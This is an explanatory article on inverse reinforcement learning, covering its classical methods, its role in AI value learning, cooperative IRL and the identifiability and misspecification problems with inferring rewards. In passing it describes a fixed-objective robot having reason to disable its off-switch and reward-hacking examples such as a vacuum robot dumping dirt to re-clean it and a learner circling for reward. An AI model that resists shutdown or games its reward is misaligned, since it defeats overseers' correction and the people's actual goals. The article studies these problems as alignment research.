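# Why inverse reinforcement learning is rarely used to learn human preferences, and what replaced it

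## What is inverse reinforcement learning, and what was it meant to do?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods that infer what someone wants from a record of what they do. Given the routes a taxi driver took, for example, an IRL program estimates how much the driver minds delay, sharp turns and slow streets. Researchers developed the classical methods between about 1998 and 2008, largely for robots and vehicles. During the 2010s, some of them began to see IRL as a way to give powerful AI systems objectives that agree with human values. It became a leading proposal for doing this, but today's large AI systems rarely use it.

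### Planning, and planning in reverse

At every junction, a taxi driver crossing Pittsburgh is in some situation, or *state*, and chooses an *action*, which is to go straight on, left or right. Her *policy* is the rule that determines her action, or the probability of each action, in each state. The sequence of states and actions from pick-up to drop-off is a *trajectory*, and a recorded trip that a learner can study is a *demonstration*. A *reward function* represents what she cares about by giving a number to each step or outcome, so that a higher total means better behaviour. For example, she might lose one point for every minute on the road and half a point for every hard left turn.

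Reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward. It usually models the problem as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, rewards, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The value V(s) of a state s under a policy is the expected discounted total reward from following that policy starting in s.

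Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from behaviour. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, posed the problem in 1998, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments* (Choi and Kim, 2011) reproduces his statement of it. The learner has measurements of an agent's behaviour over time, measurements of what the agent could sense, and a model of the physical environment, and must determine the reward function that the agent is optimising. This relies on two strong assumptions, that the learner already knows how the environment works and that the agent is optimising something.

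The practical motive was that people are bad at writing reward functions. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that programming every step of a task is laborious, so engineers specify a reward and let reinforcement learning find the steps, but even putting a peg into a hole using camera images requires a complicated reward. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives the example of highway driving. A driver trades off following distance, speed, lane, distance from the kerb and other factors, and Abbeel and Ng, though competent drivers, did not believe they could write down the weights. In practice, engineers adjusted the reward by hand until the behaviour looked right, and demonstrating the task seemed easier.

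Russell also had a scientific motive. He was thinking of computational models of human and animal behaviour, where researchers want to know the reward itself.

### Three classical forms

Andrew Ng and Russell set out three algorithms in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). In the simplest setting the learner knows the whole policy π, meaning what the driver would do at every junction in the city. If that policy is the best one, no single departure from it can pay. Write Q(s, a) for the value of taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. The condition is

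Q(s, π(s)) ≥ Q(s, a) for every state s and every action a.

At each junction, the driver's own turn must be worth at least as much as any other turn followed by her usual driving. Q is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever the action leads:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) V(s′),

where the sum runs over possible next states s′ and T(s, a, s′) is the probability of landing in each. The values depend on the rewards in a simple way. If T now stands for the table of transition probabilities under the driver's policy and R for the list of rewards that she collects, then V = R + γTV, which rearranges to V = (I − γT)⁻¹R. The unknown rewards therefore enter the condition only in a linear way, and a computer can search for rewards that satisfy it by linear programming, a standard and efficient technique.

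The difficulty is that far too many rewards satisfy it. A reward of zero everywhere always does, since every policy is then equally good. Ng and Russell added a rule of thumb: prefer the reward under which the observed policy beats its rivals most clearly. In Choi and Kim's version the program maximises

Σ [Q(s, π(s)) − Q(s, a)] − λ‖R‖₁,

where the sum runs over all states and all actions the expert did not choose, and the last term is a penalty that favours rewards with few non-zero entries. This yields one answer, though nothing in the driver's behaviour picks out that answer as hers.

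Abbeel and Ng made a virtue of this. They stopped asking for the true reward and asked only for a policy that would do as well as the expert under it, whatever it was. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of each state, R(s) = w · φ(s), where φ(s) might record whether the car has just hit another and which lane it is in. For any policy they then defined the *feature expectations*

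μ(π) = E[Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ)],

the discounted amount of each feature that the policy accumulates on average. The value of a policy is just w · μ(π). So if the learner's feature expectations lie within a small distance ε of the expert's, its total reward also lies within ε of the expert's, for every set of weights of bounded size. The learner never needs to find out which weights are correct.

Their algorithm begins with a random policy. It finds the weights under which the expert most outperforms every policy found so far, then uses ordinary reinforcement learning to compute the best policy for those weights. It repeats these steps, including the new policy in the comparison each time, and stops when no weights give the expert an advantage larger than ε. A person can then choose among the policies, or the program can mix them.

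Abbeel and Ng tested this on a simulated highway, with two minutes of demonstration for each of five driving styles. The learned policies reproduced every style, judged by eye because there was no true reward to score them against. In the "nice" style, which put avoiding collisions first, the weight on collisions was −0.077. In the "nasty" style, where the demonstrator tried to hit as many cars as possible, it was +0.234, because the method adopts whatever purpose the demonstrator has. In another style, the demonstrator kept to the middle lane and ignored other cars. The collision weight was slightly positive (0.009), although the style involved no wish to hit anyone. Abbeel and Ng noted that their theory guarantees nothing about the weights themselves.

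Matching averages still leaves a choice, because many different policies, and many mixtures of policies, have the same feature expectations. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, settled it with a principle from statistics: among all the probability distributions that fit the data, take the one with the highest entropy, which is the most evenly spread and so adds no preference that the data do not require. For a world without chance events, that principle leads to

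P(ζ) = exp(θ · f(ζ)) / Z(θ).

Here ζ is a trajectory, f(ζ) counts its features (miles of motorway, number of left turns), θ holds the reward weights, and Z(θ) is the sum over all possible trajectories that makes the probabilities add up to one. Trajectories with equal rewards are equally likely, and each extra point of reward multiplies the probability by about 2.7. To fit the weights, the program compares the feature counts in the demonstrations with those the model currently predicts, and moves the weights in the direction of the difference. When the two agree, Abbeel and Ng's guarantee applies again. Each comparison requires a pass over the whole road network, which suggests why such methods come to need a lot of computation.

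A person who chooses this way is *Boltzmann-rational*. She picks each option with probability proportional to the exponential of its value, so she picks better options more often. Suppose a driver chooses between two routes, and each extra minute lowers a route's value by one point. If the routes differ by one minute, she takes the faster one 73% of the time. If they differ by three minutes, she takes it about 95% of the time. Many versions multiply the value by a constant that sets how reliable the person is. A single wrong turn violates Ng and Russell's condition, but a Boltzmann-rational driver can take some bad routes, as long as she takes worse ones less often.

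The rule gives different results when applied to single actions than when applied to whole trajectories. Ramachandran and Amir applied it to actions in their 2007 Bayesian version of IRL, which returns a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single answer. Ziebart and colleagues objected with the example of a small map where three equally good routes connect two points, and two of the routes share their first stretch. If the rule applies to actions, a driver takes the separate route half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time, only because of where the roads fork. The trajectory version gives each route a probability of one third.

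Ziebart and colleagues tested their model on satellite-positioning records from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, covering more than 100,000 miles over twelve weeks. The road network had over 300,000 segments, and 22 features described any path through it. On 7,403 trips held back from training, the model's most likely route shared an average of 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took. The action-by-action model reached 77.3%. Simply assuming that drivers take the fastest route reached 72.4%, so much of the model's accuracy could be achieved without learning any preferences.

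### Why not simply copy?

Researchers can train a model to copy what an expert did in each state without inferring a reward. Those who preferred IRL thought that a reward would carry over to new settings better than a copied policy. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) argues that even a slight change in the environment, such as actions becoming less predictable, can make a learned policy useless, while the reward still holds and at most needs extending to new states. For example, if a city closes a bridge, a copied habit of turning towards it would lead drivers the wrong way, but a dislike of slow streets would still help them choose a route. The taxi study relied on this by assuming that one set of weights applied to every trip, whatever the destination.

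A reward is also more compact than a policy. A Pittsburgh driver's policy needs an instruction for each of 300,000 road segments, and a new set for each destination, while Ziebart and colleagues described the driver's reward with little more than 22 weights. Learning fewer numbers should take fewer demonstrations. In one of Abbeel and Ng's experiments, on a 128 by 128 grid, their algorithm approached the expert's performance with far fewer sample trajectories than three methods that copied the expert. But those methods were crude; one repeated the expert's action in any cell where it had seen the expert and moved at random everywhere else.

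Researchers also hoped that inverse reinforcement learning would let a machine outperform its teacher. A machine that copies a driver can at best match her, but one that knows what she is trying to achieve, and has a better map or quicker reactions, can find routes she would have preferred to her own. None of the classical guarantees covers this kind of improvement. Abbeel and Ng's covers only performance close to the expert's. If a method assumes that the expert behaves perfectly, the machine can outperform her only through abilities or information she lacks. To improve on her judgement, it would need to distinguish her mistakes from what she wants, which is a harder problem.

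### From driving to human values

The argument that brought IRL into AI safety was about very capable machines whose objectives leave something out. Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, argued that a system optimising an objective that depends on only some of the variables it controls will often push the others to extreme values. One of those may be something people care about, so, in Russell's words, "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want." *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) retells a milder example from Russell's textbook with Peter Norvig, in which a vacuum robot rewarded for cleaning up dirt dumps the dirt out and cleans it up again.

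If people cannot write the objective down completely, the machine might learn it from them. An essay on Edge, a website for scientists' essays, suggested IRL as one way to do this. For example, a household robot that watches its owner make coffee in the morning learns something about how desirable coffee is in some circumstances. By January 2017, Russell (2017) had condensed the programme into three principles in his conference slides. The first is that the robot's only objective is to realise human values as fully as possible. The second is that it is initially uncertain what those values are. The third is that human behaviour is the best source of information about them, and IRL is a method for learning from that behaviour.

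The robot's uncertainty about its objective was also meant to make it accept being switched off. A robot with a fixed objective has a reason to disable its off-switch, because it cannot achieve the objective once it is off. Russell argued that a robot trying to serve a person's values, but uncertain what they are, has a reason to leave the switch alone, because the person will press it only if that leads to a better outcome by her own values. This argument assumes that the person uses the switch correctly. If she presses it by mistake, or fails to press it when she should, she gives the robot worse information.

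Plain IRL does not quite fit this programme, for two reasons that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues set out. First, a robot that infers a person's reward for drinking coffee and adopts it as its own will try to drink coffee itself. This is easy to fix by making the robot's objective to maximise the person's reward. The deeper problem is that IRL assumes the person acts as if nobody were watching, whereas people who want a machine to learn will explain, exaggerate, and show it where the spare coffee is.

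Cooperative IRL describes a game between a person and a robot. The person knows the reward function, and the robot has only a prior belief about it. Both act, each sees what the other does, and both receive the person's reward as their payoff. This shared payoff gives the person a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, without separate instructions to do so.

In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and a robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1 and only she knows it. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she considers only the value of her own items, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot infers that she prefers staples and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02,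 but the robot infers that she values the two about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. In the best joint solution, she makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, roughly 0.45 to 0.55. The expert demonstrator that IRL assumes would do so only if θ were exactly 0.5.

The same team used a simulated navigation task to compare demonstrations that were optimal in isolation with demonstrations chosen to teach the robot the reward function. They tested 500 randomly drawn reward functions in each condition and measured regret, the reward the robot lost by not knowing the true reward function. Teaching demonstrations reduced regret from 11.3 to 0.2 when the reward function had three features, and from 16.1 to 4.3 when it had ten. An algorithm played the human throughout, so the experiment shows how much good teaching would help such a robot, but not whether people teach that way.

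In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI risk research, Dylan Hadfield-Menell himself called cooperative IRL games "first and foremost" an analytical tool rather than presenting them as a design to build. He said that programming the systems of the time as solutions to these games would not meaningfully reduce the gravest risks on its own, because inference methods could not yet track uncertainty about human goals at that level.

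By this point, IRL referred to two rather different goals. Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning* places them at opposite ends of a spectrum. In the narrow sense, a machine learns the subgoals a person is pursuing now, such as putting an appointment in the diary. In the ambitious sense, it learns her preferences over very long-term outcomes, well enough to keep pursuing them if she died tomorrow, or to rebuild the kind of civilisation people would want if humanity disappeared. Rohin Shah, who worked on IRL at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, explained the reasoning behind the ambitious goal to AXRP (2020). A superintelligent system would look like it was maximising a utility function (a score over outcomes), so it should be given the right one, and IRL was a natural way to find it. Shah said he no longer agreed with this reasoning.

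Abbeel and Ng's guarantee is nearly enough for the narrow aim. A navigation system can serve a driver well even if the weights it learns differ from hers, as long as the streets it later navigates resemble the ones it learned from. The ambitious aim, however, requires the reward itself to be correct, including in situations that no demonstration covers, where two rewards that fit the demonstrations equally well can lead to opposite actions.

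## Why does behaviour not determine a reward?

Suppose the demonstrator never makes a mistake and the learner knows exactly what she does in every state. The learner still cannot work out her reward function, because many reward functions lead to the same behaviour. A reward function is *partially identifiable* when even unlimited data leave several candidates that fit equally well.

A reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because it makes no action worse than another. Amin and Singh (2016) pointed out in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that further observation cannot rule it out. A learner can exclude it only by assuming something about the demonstrator. For example, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, assume that she takes every optimal action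 at least some of the time. If she never turns left at a certain junction, turning left must then be worse than what she does there, so the reward cannot be zero everywhere.

Scaling the reward matters less, because a perfect demonstrator behaves the same if every reward doubles, just as a shopper buys the same things whether prices are in dollars or cents. Amin and Singh treat such rewards as different ways of writing the same incentives, because they produce the same behaviour in every environment. Adding a constant to the reward at every step also leaves behaviour unchanged, as long as the task never ends. If reaching a goal ends the task, a positive constant can give the demonstrator a reason to avoid the goal.

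### One route, several rewards

The harmful cases are rewards that have the same best behaviour on one map but different best behaviour on another. Suppose a driver starts at s0. She can stay there or go to s1, and from s1 she can stay or go to the goal, where the trip ends. The discount factor is 0.9. Reward R1 gives 10 for reaching the goal and 0 for anything else. Reward R3 gives 4.5 for going from s0 to s1 and 5 for going from s1 to the goal.

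Under R1, driving straight to the goal is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, because the 10 points arrive one step late. Under R3 it is worth 4.5 + 0.9 × 5, which is also 9. Waiting anywhere only delays the points, so "go, go" is the single best policy under both rewards. A learner that watches a perfect driver on this map therefore has no evidence for choosing R1 over R3, or R3 over R1.

Now suppose the city opens a road from s1 back to s0, and using it pays nothing. Under R1 the driver ignores it, since reaching the goal from s1 is worth 10 and turning back is worth at most 8.1. Under R3, however, she can collect 4.5 points for reaching s1, drive back for free and collect them again. Circling in this way is worth

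4.5 × (1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + …) = 4.5 / 0.19 ≈ 23.7,

which is far more than the 9 points for finishing the trip. A machine that had learned R3 from flawless demonstrations would circle forever and never arrive.

Something similar happened in 1998 to researchers who were teaching a program to ride a bicycle. They rewarded it for progress towards a goal, and it learned to ride in a loop and collect the reward indefinitely. The following year Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced well-known bugs of this kind to extra rewards that lacked a particular form. That form is now known as *potential shaping*. It gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ by action a to

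R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The potential adds γΦ(s′) to the driver's reward when she arrives at s′ and subtracts Φ(s′) when she moves on. The subtraction comes one step later, so after discounting the two cancel exactly. Over a whole trajectory only −Φ(s) remains, where s is the state she started from. She cannot change where she started, so every policy's total discounted reward shifts by the same amount and their ranking stays the same.

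Giving s1 a potential of 5, and the other two places a potential of 0, turns R1 into a third reward, R2:

| Move | R1 | R2 | R3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at s0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| s0 to s1 | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Stay at s1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| s1 to goal | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| New road, s1 to s0 | 0 | −5 | 0 |

R2 and R3 differ in only two rows. Under R2 the new road takes away 5 points, so a full circuit earns 4.5 − 0.9 × 5 = 0 and the driver has no reason to circle. R3 also gives her 4.5 points on arrival at s1 but does not take them back when she returns to s0. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that apart from scaling, any change to a reward that is not potential shaping can make the best policy worse in some environment.

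### What a policy reveals

Skalse and colleagues worked out exactly which rewards remain possible for several kinds of demonstrator. An optimal policy, from someone who takes every optimal action at least some of the time, fixes the reward up to *optimality-preserving transformations*. R′ is such a transformation of R if there is a number Ψ(s) for each state that satisfies

Σ T(s, a, s′) [R′(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s) for every state s and action a,

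with equality exactly when a is optimal under R. T(s, a, s′) is again the transition probability, and Ψ(s) is the value of each state under the new reward. Optimal actions must achieve that value and all other actions must fall short of it, by any amount. On the original map R3 passes this test with Ψ equal to 9 at s0, 5 at s1 and 0 at the goal. Going achieves the required value in both places, while staying gives 8.1 at s0 and 4.5 at s1. R3 would still pass if staying at s1 cost a million points, because a perfect driver never stays there.

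A Boltzmann-rational driver sometimes stays, and how often depends on how much less staying is worth than going. Suppose each action is valued as if she acts optimally afterwards, and β, the constant that sets how reliable she is, equals 1. At s0, staying is worth 0.9 points less than going under both R1 and R3, so she stays 29% of the time under either reward. At s1, staying is worth 1 point less under R1 but only half a point less under R3, so she stays 27% of the time under R1 and 38% under R3. With enough observations, the learner can tell which reward she has, even without knowing β, because she stays more often at s0 than at s1 under R1, and less often under R3.

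But her slips do not distinguish R1 from R2. Under R2, going from s1 is worth 5 and staying is worth −0.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 4, so the gap is again 1 point. Potential shaping always lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, and her choices depend only on the differences between those values.

Skalse and colleagues proved that a Boltzmann-rational policy fixes the reward up to potential shaping and one further change, *S′-redistribution*. This moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the average the same:

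Σ T(s, a, s′) R′(s, a, s′) = Σ T(s, a, s′) R(s, a, s′) for every state s and action a.

For example, suppose a ferry lands on the north bank half the time and on the south bank otherwise. A passenger who values each landing at 5 will take the ferry as often as one who values the north bank at 10 and the south bank at 0. She can choose whether to board but not where she lands, so her choices contain no information about which bank she prefers.

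S′-redistribution also allows any reward for a move that cannot happen. This affects the driver because nobody could drive from s1 to s0 before the new road opened. Suppose a learner uses her slips to rule out R3 and settles on R2, then assumes the new road has a reward of 0. It will circle just as it would under R3, because R2 needs a reward of −5 on that road and no demonstration on the old map could have revealed it.

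A count by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, shows how much remains open. They studied a close relative of the Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, who earns a bonus for keeping her choices varied. With n states and k actions, a reward that depends on the state and the action consists of n × k numbers. The policy supplies only n × (k − 1), because the probabilities in each state must add up to one. This leaves n numbers free, one for each state. The learner can choose any value v(s) for every state, and the reward

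R(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s, a, s′) v(s′)

will then reproduce the observed policy π exactly, where λ is the size of the bonus. For a road network with 300,000 segments, that means 300,000 free numbers. Ziebart and colleagues avoided most of this freedom in the taxi study by describing the reward with 22 features, but this was an assumption they made about drivers, and the recorded trips could not confirm it.

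### Using the reward somewhere else

The remaining freedom in the reward can be disastrous if the learner applies the reward in a new environment. Suppose the true reward is R₁, and the transition probabilities are τ₁ in the environment where the machine learns and τ₂ in the one where it will act. Skalse and colleagues proved that, for any choice of numbers L(s, a), there is a reward R₂ that fits the demonstrations as well as R₁ does, but gives an expected reward of exactly L(s, a) for taking action a in state s in the new environment, for every s and a where τ₁ and τ₂ differ.

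The proof requires an R₂ that, for each state and action, has one average under the old probabilities and another under the new ones. These two linear equations always have a solution, because two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other. Suppose the ferry company improves its steering and now reaches the north bank 60% of the time instead of 50%. Rewards of −520 for the north bank and 530 for the south bank average 5 under the old odds, so they fit the passenger's behaviour. Under the new odds they average −100, so a machine that had learned them would not board.

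Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that even if the environment changes in only one state, two rewards that fit the same behaviour can be as far apart as their distance measure allows. They give the example of an agent on a slippery grid, where a step to the right lands straight to the right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. One reward gives 1 point for each of those landings. Another could subtract 1 point for landing straight to the right and give 2 for each diagonal, which also averages 1. Both rewards reverse the signs for steps to the left. The two rewards agree while the grid is slippery, but if the agent always lands where it aims, it goes right under the first reward and left under the second.

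Changing the discount factor causes a similar problem, because the rewards added by a potential cancel only at the discount used to calculate them. If s1 has a potential of −100 in the driver's example, moving there gives a reward of −90 and reaching the goal from there gives 110. At a discount of 0.9, the trip is still worth −90 + 0.9 × 110 = 9. A machine that plans with a discount of 0.8 values it at −90 + 0.8 × 110 = −2 and never leaves s0, although the trip would be worth 8 under R1.

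The seriousness of these results depends on which rewards the learner considers. The transfer theorem applies only if rewards can depend on the next state. If they can depend only on the current state and action, S′-redistribution cannot change them. That restriction is sometimes reasonable, but a ferry passenger presumably cares where she lands. The restriction also doesn't rule out potential shaping. Every action on the driver's map has a single outcome, so R1, R2 and R3 can all be written as rewards for the current state and action, and R3 still makes the machine circle.

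The theorems also describe the worst case. Few learners would choose −520 and 530 when 5 and 5 fit equally well. Skalse and Abate note that a learner that prefers simple rewards can have better guarantees if the true reward is probably simple too and all the simple rewards that fit the data are close to it. But R3 is about as simple as R1, and a designer who wanted to encourage progress might well write it by hand.

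### When the ambiguity does no harm

This ambiguity does not matter if the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational and the environment and discount stay the same. Skalse and Abate proved that the learned reward then ranks every policy in the same order as the true reward. A perfect demonstrator gives a weaker guarantee, because her behaviour determines only which policies are best. Suppose a half-trained machine drives to s1 and stops there. This is worth nothing under R1 or R2 but 4.5 points under R3, half the value of the whole trip. Reinforcement learning often fails to reach the best policy, so the ranking of the other policies matters in practice.

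But accepting this defence means giving up much of the case for IRL. Researchers wanted a reward largely because they expected it to still apply when the environment changed, for example when a bridge closure altered the transition probabilities. In the original environment, IRL may still need fewer demonstrations than copying, and Abbeel and Ng's guarantee still holds, but neither benefit requires the learner to know what the demonstrator wants.

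### Watching in several environments

A more ambitious reply is to observe behaviour in more varied environments. Watching the driver once after the new road opens would distinguish R1 from R3, because she would head for the goal under one and turn back under the other. Amin and Singh argued that the ambiguity from scaling, constants and the zero reward is unavoidable, but that a learner can remove the rest by choosing the environments in which it observes behaviour.

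In one example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square x, and the path sometimes passes through a square y. The agent could care only about x, or also a little about y, and behave the same way. Moving the walls shows that it does care about y. In another maze, the agent prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most four, so the learner can estimate roughly how much the agent values each square.

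If the experimenter can rearrange the world without limit, very few environments are enough to estimate the reward. Amin and Singh's algorithm first finds the best state. It pairs up the states and lets the agent choose in each pair whether to stay or switch, which halves the number of candidates each round. It finds the worst state in the same way. For every other state, it then offers a choice between staying there for certain and a gamble between the best and worst states, and adjusts the odds until the agent is nearly indifferent. The number of environments grows only with the logarithm of d/ε, where d is the number of states and ε is the error allowed. For 100 states and an error of 1% of the reward range, about 20 environments would be enough.

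Amin and Singh called such control over the agent's world unrealistic, so they also studied an experimenter who can only build walls on a 10 by 10 grid. One square was worth 10 points, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. When the learner saw only one maze, even the best of many combinations of maze and settings misjudged some square by more than 5 points, which is enough to confuse a square worth 1 with the one worth 10.

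Cao and colleagues found that a demonstrator's policies in two environments can together determine her reward up to a constant. They do so if her reward is the same in both environments and the transition probabilities or discount factors differ enough that only constant potentials can change the reward in the same way in both. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes how identification can fail. If one potential in the first environment and another in the second turn the true reward into the same false one, the false reward fits both sets of observations. If the environments barely meet the condition, small errors in estimating the policies can still become large errors in the reward.

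How much behaviour reveals about the reward also depends on the demonstrator's noise. According to *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), identifying the reward is harder when experts always take the best action, because their choices show which action is best but not by how much. Amin and Singh can learn from perfect agents only because their experimenter keeps changing the odds until the agent switches actions.

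Even in cooperative IRL, where the person tries to teach the robot, the robot still needs to observe the person in a variety of environments. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues considered only a single environment, so the reward remains ambiguous, and suggests combining their cooperative game with observation across several tasks.

Recent work tries to learn from varied environments with fewer demonstrations. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the learner choose from a fixed set of environments. It first tries each in turn, then repeatedly requests demonstrations in whichever environment would most reduce its remaining uncertainty about the reward. In their experiments, this took up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods to learn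 a reward that transferred equally well. The method suits settings where the environment is easy to change and demonstrations are hard to collect, such as a driving simulator with adjustable road conditions.

People's values are a harder case, because nobody can change a person's circumstances at will to see what she would do, and the situations that matter most may be ones nobody has faced. Even in ordinary applications, *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Tran, Wan and colleagues, 2026) notes that transfer to a new environment places strict demands on the data, because it leads people into states they seldom visited before. The paper proposes pooling observations of many people in the same environment, so that one person's record can cover states another never visited. This works only if those people's rewards are combinations of a few shared components.

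Villin and colleagues' guarantee also assumes that the demonstrator's choices follow the model, with a known level of noise. When they don't, the error in transfer grows in proportion to how far her behaviour falls short of optimal.

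## What if the demonstrator makes mistakes?

People often act against their own interests, and their mistakes follow patterns. They put off unpleasant tasks, underestimate how long work will take, and give in to cravings. An IRL program has only the actions to learn from, so it needs an assumption about when and how people make mistakes. This assumption, the *error model*, determines which actions the machine will copy and which it will correct. The Boltzmann-rational rule is one such model, in which mistakes are random and worse ones are rarer.

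Suppose a man wants to stop smoking but accepts a cigarette on 80% of the evenings when a friend offers him one. In a Boltzmann model with β = 1, the odds of accepting equal the exponential of the difference in value between accepting and refusing. His odds are 0.8/0.2 = 4, so the model concludes that he values accepting by

ln 4 ≈ 1.39 points

more than refusing. If he in fact values refusing by 1 point more, the estimate has the wrong sign and is off by 2.39 points. More data only make the wrong answer more certain. After 100 evenings the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.9 to 1.9, and after 10,000 evenings from 1.34 to 1.44. Adjusting β doesn't help either. Setting it to 2 halves the estimate, but no positive value of β makes the estimate negative.

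This is *misspecification*, a mismatch between how people really choose and how the learning algorithm assumes they choose. We could add cravings to the model, but then we could no longer infer what he values from his behaviour alone. Let v be the value he places on accepting, and let b be the strength of a craving that pulls him towards the cigarette without changing what he values. His behaviour determines only the sum, v + b = 1.39. A man with v = −1 and a craving of 2.39 accepts as often as a man with v = 1.39 and no craving. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) also uses a daily smoker who wishes to quit to illustrate that a model can predict someone's behaviour well and still fail to identify what he values.

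The wrong reward can even predict behaviour better than the right one. Suppose a pianist practises scales for 364 days because she wants to play well in a concert on the 365th. A learner that infers she enjoys scales will predict every day but the last correctly. A learner that has the right goal, but a slightly wrong model of how she plans her practice, could easily make more mistakes.

### The easy goal inference problem

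Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, isolated this difficulty in a 2015 essay by assuming away all the others. He imagined a learner with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The learner must find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. Christiano called this the "easy goal inference problem" because the learner has these advantages, but he considered it far from solved.

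Collecting more data, the usual remedy, won't help because the table already contains everything that watching the person could reveal. Aiming for predictive accuracy, the usual standard of success in machine learning, doesn't help either, because a perfectly accurate model of a person reproduces her mistakes. To do better than she does, a machine needs information about which parts of her behaviour to discard. Christiano wrote that the error model "isn't an afterthought — it's the main affair" because only the error model contains that information.

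He doubted that anyone could write a good one. Human decisions come from many interacting processes that evolution shaped for reproduction. He thought that describing how people depart from the rational pursuit of fixed goals was probably no easier than describing all of their behaviour. If researchers found a principled answer to what the brain optimises, it would most likely be something like reproductive success, which is not what anyone means by human values. Progress in cognitive science might also show that the question is not well defined.

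Christiano thought that inferring users' goals, as IRL does, was a particularly promising approach to AI safety, partly because researchers could start building and testing such systems at once. But he objected to the assumption that good enough data and computers would let researchers extract someone's real values from her behaviour.

### Why the simplest explanation can be wrong

When two theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked whether that would work here. They describe a person as a pair, a reward function R and a *planner* p. The planner takes a reward function and returns a policy, and it contains all of the person's skill, biases and weaknesses. A pair fits the person if p(R) = π, where π is her actual policy. As in Christiano's problem,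 the learner knows π perfectly.

Without further assumptions, the learner cannot rule out any reward function R, because a planner that ignores R and always returns the demonstrator's policy π would also explain the behavior. Nor can the learner choose a safe policy. For any policy it chooses, at least one of the candidate reward functions makes its loss half as large as the worst possible loss.

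A planner that ignores its input looks contrived, so a preference for simple explanations ought to remove it. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs an object. Three absurd, or *degenerate*, pairs turn out to be very simple. Here they are for a smoker who accepts every cigarette, together with the explanation most people would give and that explanation's mirror image:

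| Pair | Planner | Reward | What a machine serving this reward would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | Pursues the reward but gives in to cravings | Health is good | Help him stop |
| Degenerate | Returns his actual policy, whatever the reward | Zero everywhere | Anything at all |
| Degenerate | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever he does, 0 for anything else | Keep him smoking |
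| Degenerate | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever he does, 0 for anything else | Stop him from doing anything he now does |
| Mirror image | Reverses the reward, then plans like the sensible planner | Health is bad | Ruin his health |

The proof that the degenerate pairs are simple has two steps. First, one short instruction, "apply p to R", turns any pair that fits the smoker into his policy, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy. Second, a few lines of code turn the policy into any of the three degenerate pairs. The second degenerate pair, for example, needs only a reward that checks whether an action matches the policy and a planner that picks the action with the highest reward. The complexity of each degenerate pair is therefore within a small constant of the lowest possible for any pair that fits.

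The planner −p reverses the sign of its reward before planning, so it produces the same policy from −R that p produces from R: (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π. Adding the two minus signs takes almost no code, so a person's reward and its exact opposite are about equally simple.

These results depend on the programming language, because the same object can have a shorter description in one language than in another. Someone could invent a language in which a single symbol stands for the sensible pair. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that the basic steps, such as applying a planner or reversing a sign, take little code, and they prove both results under that requirement.

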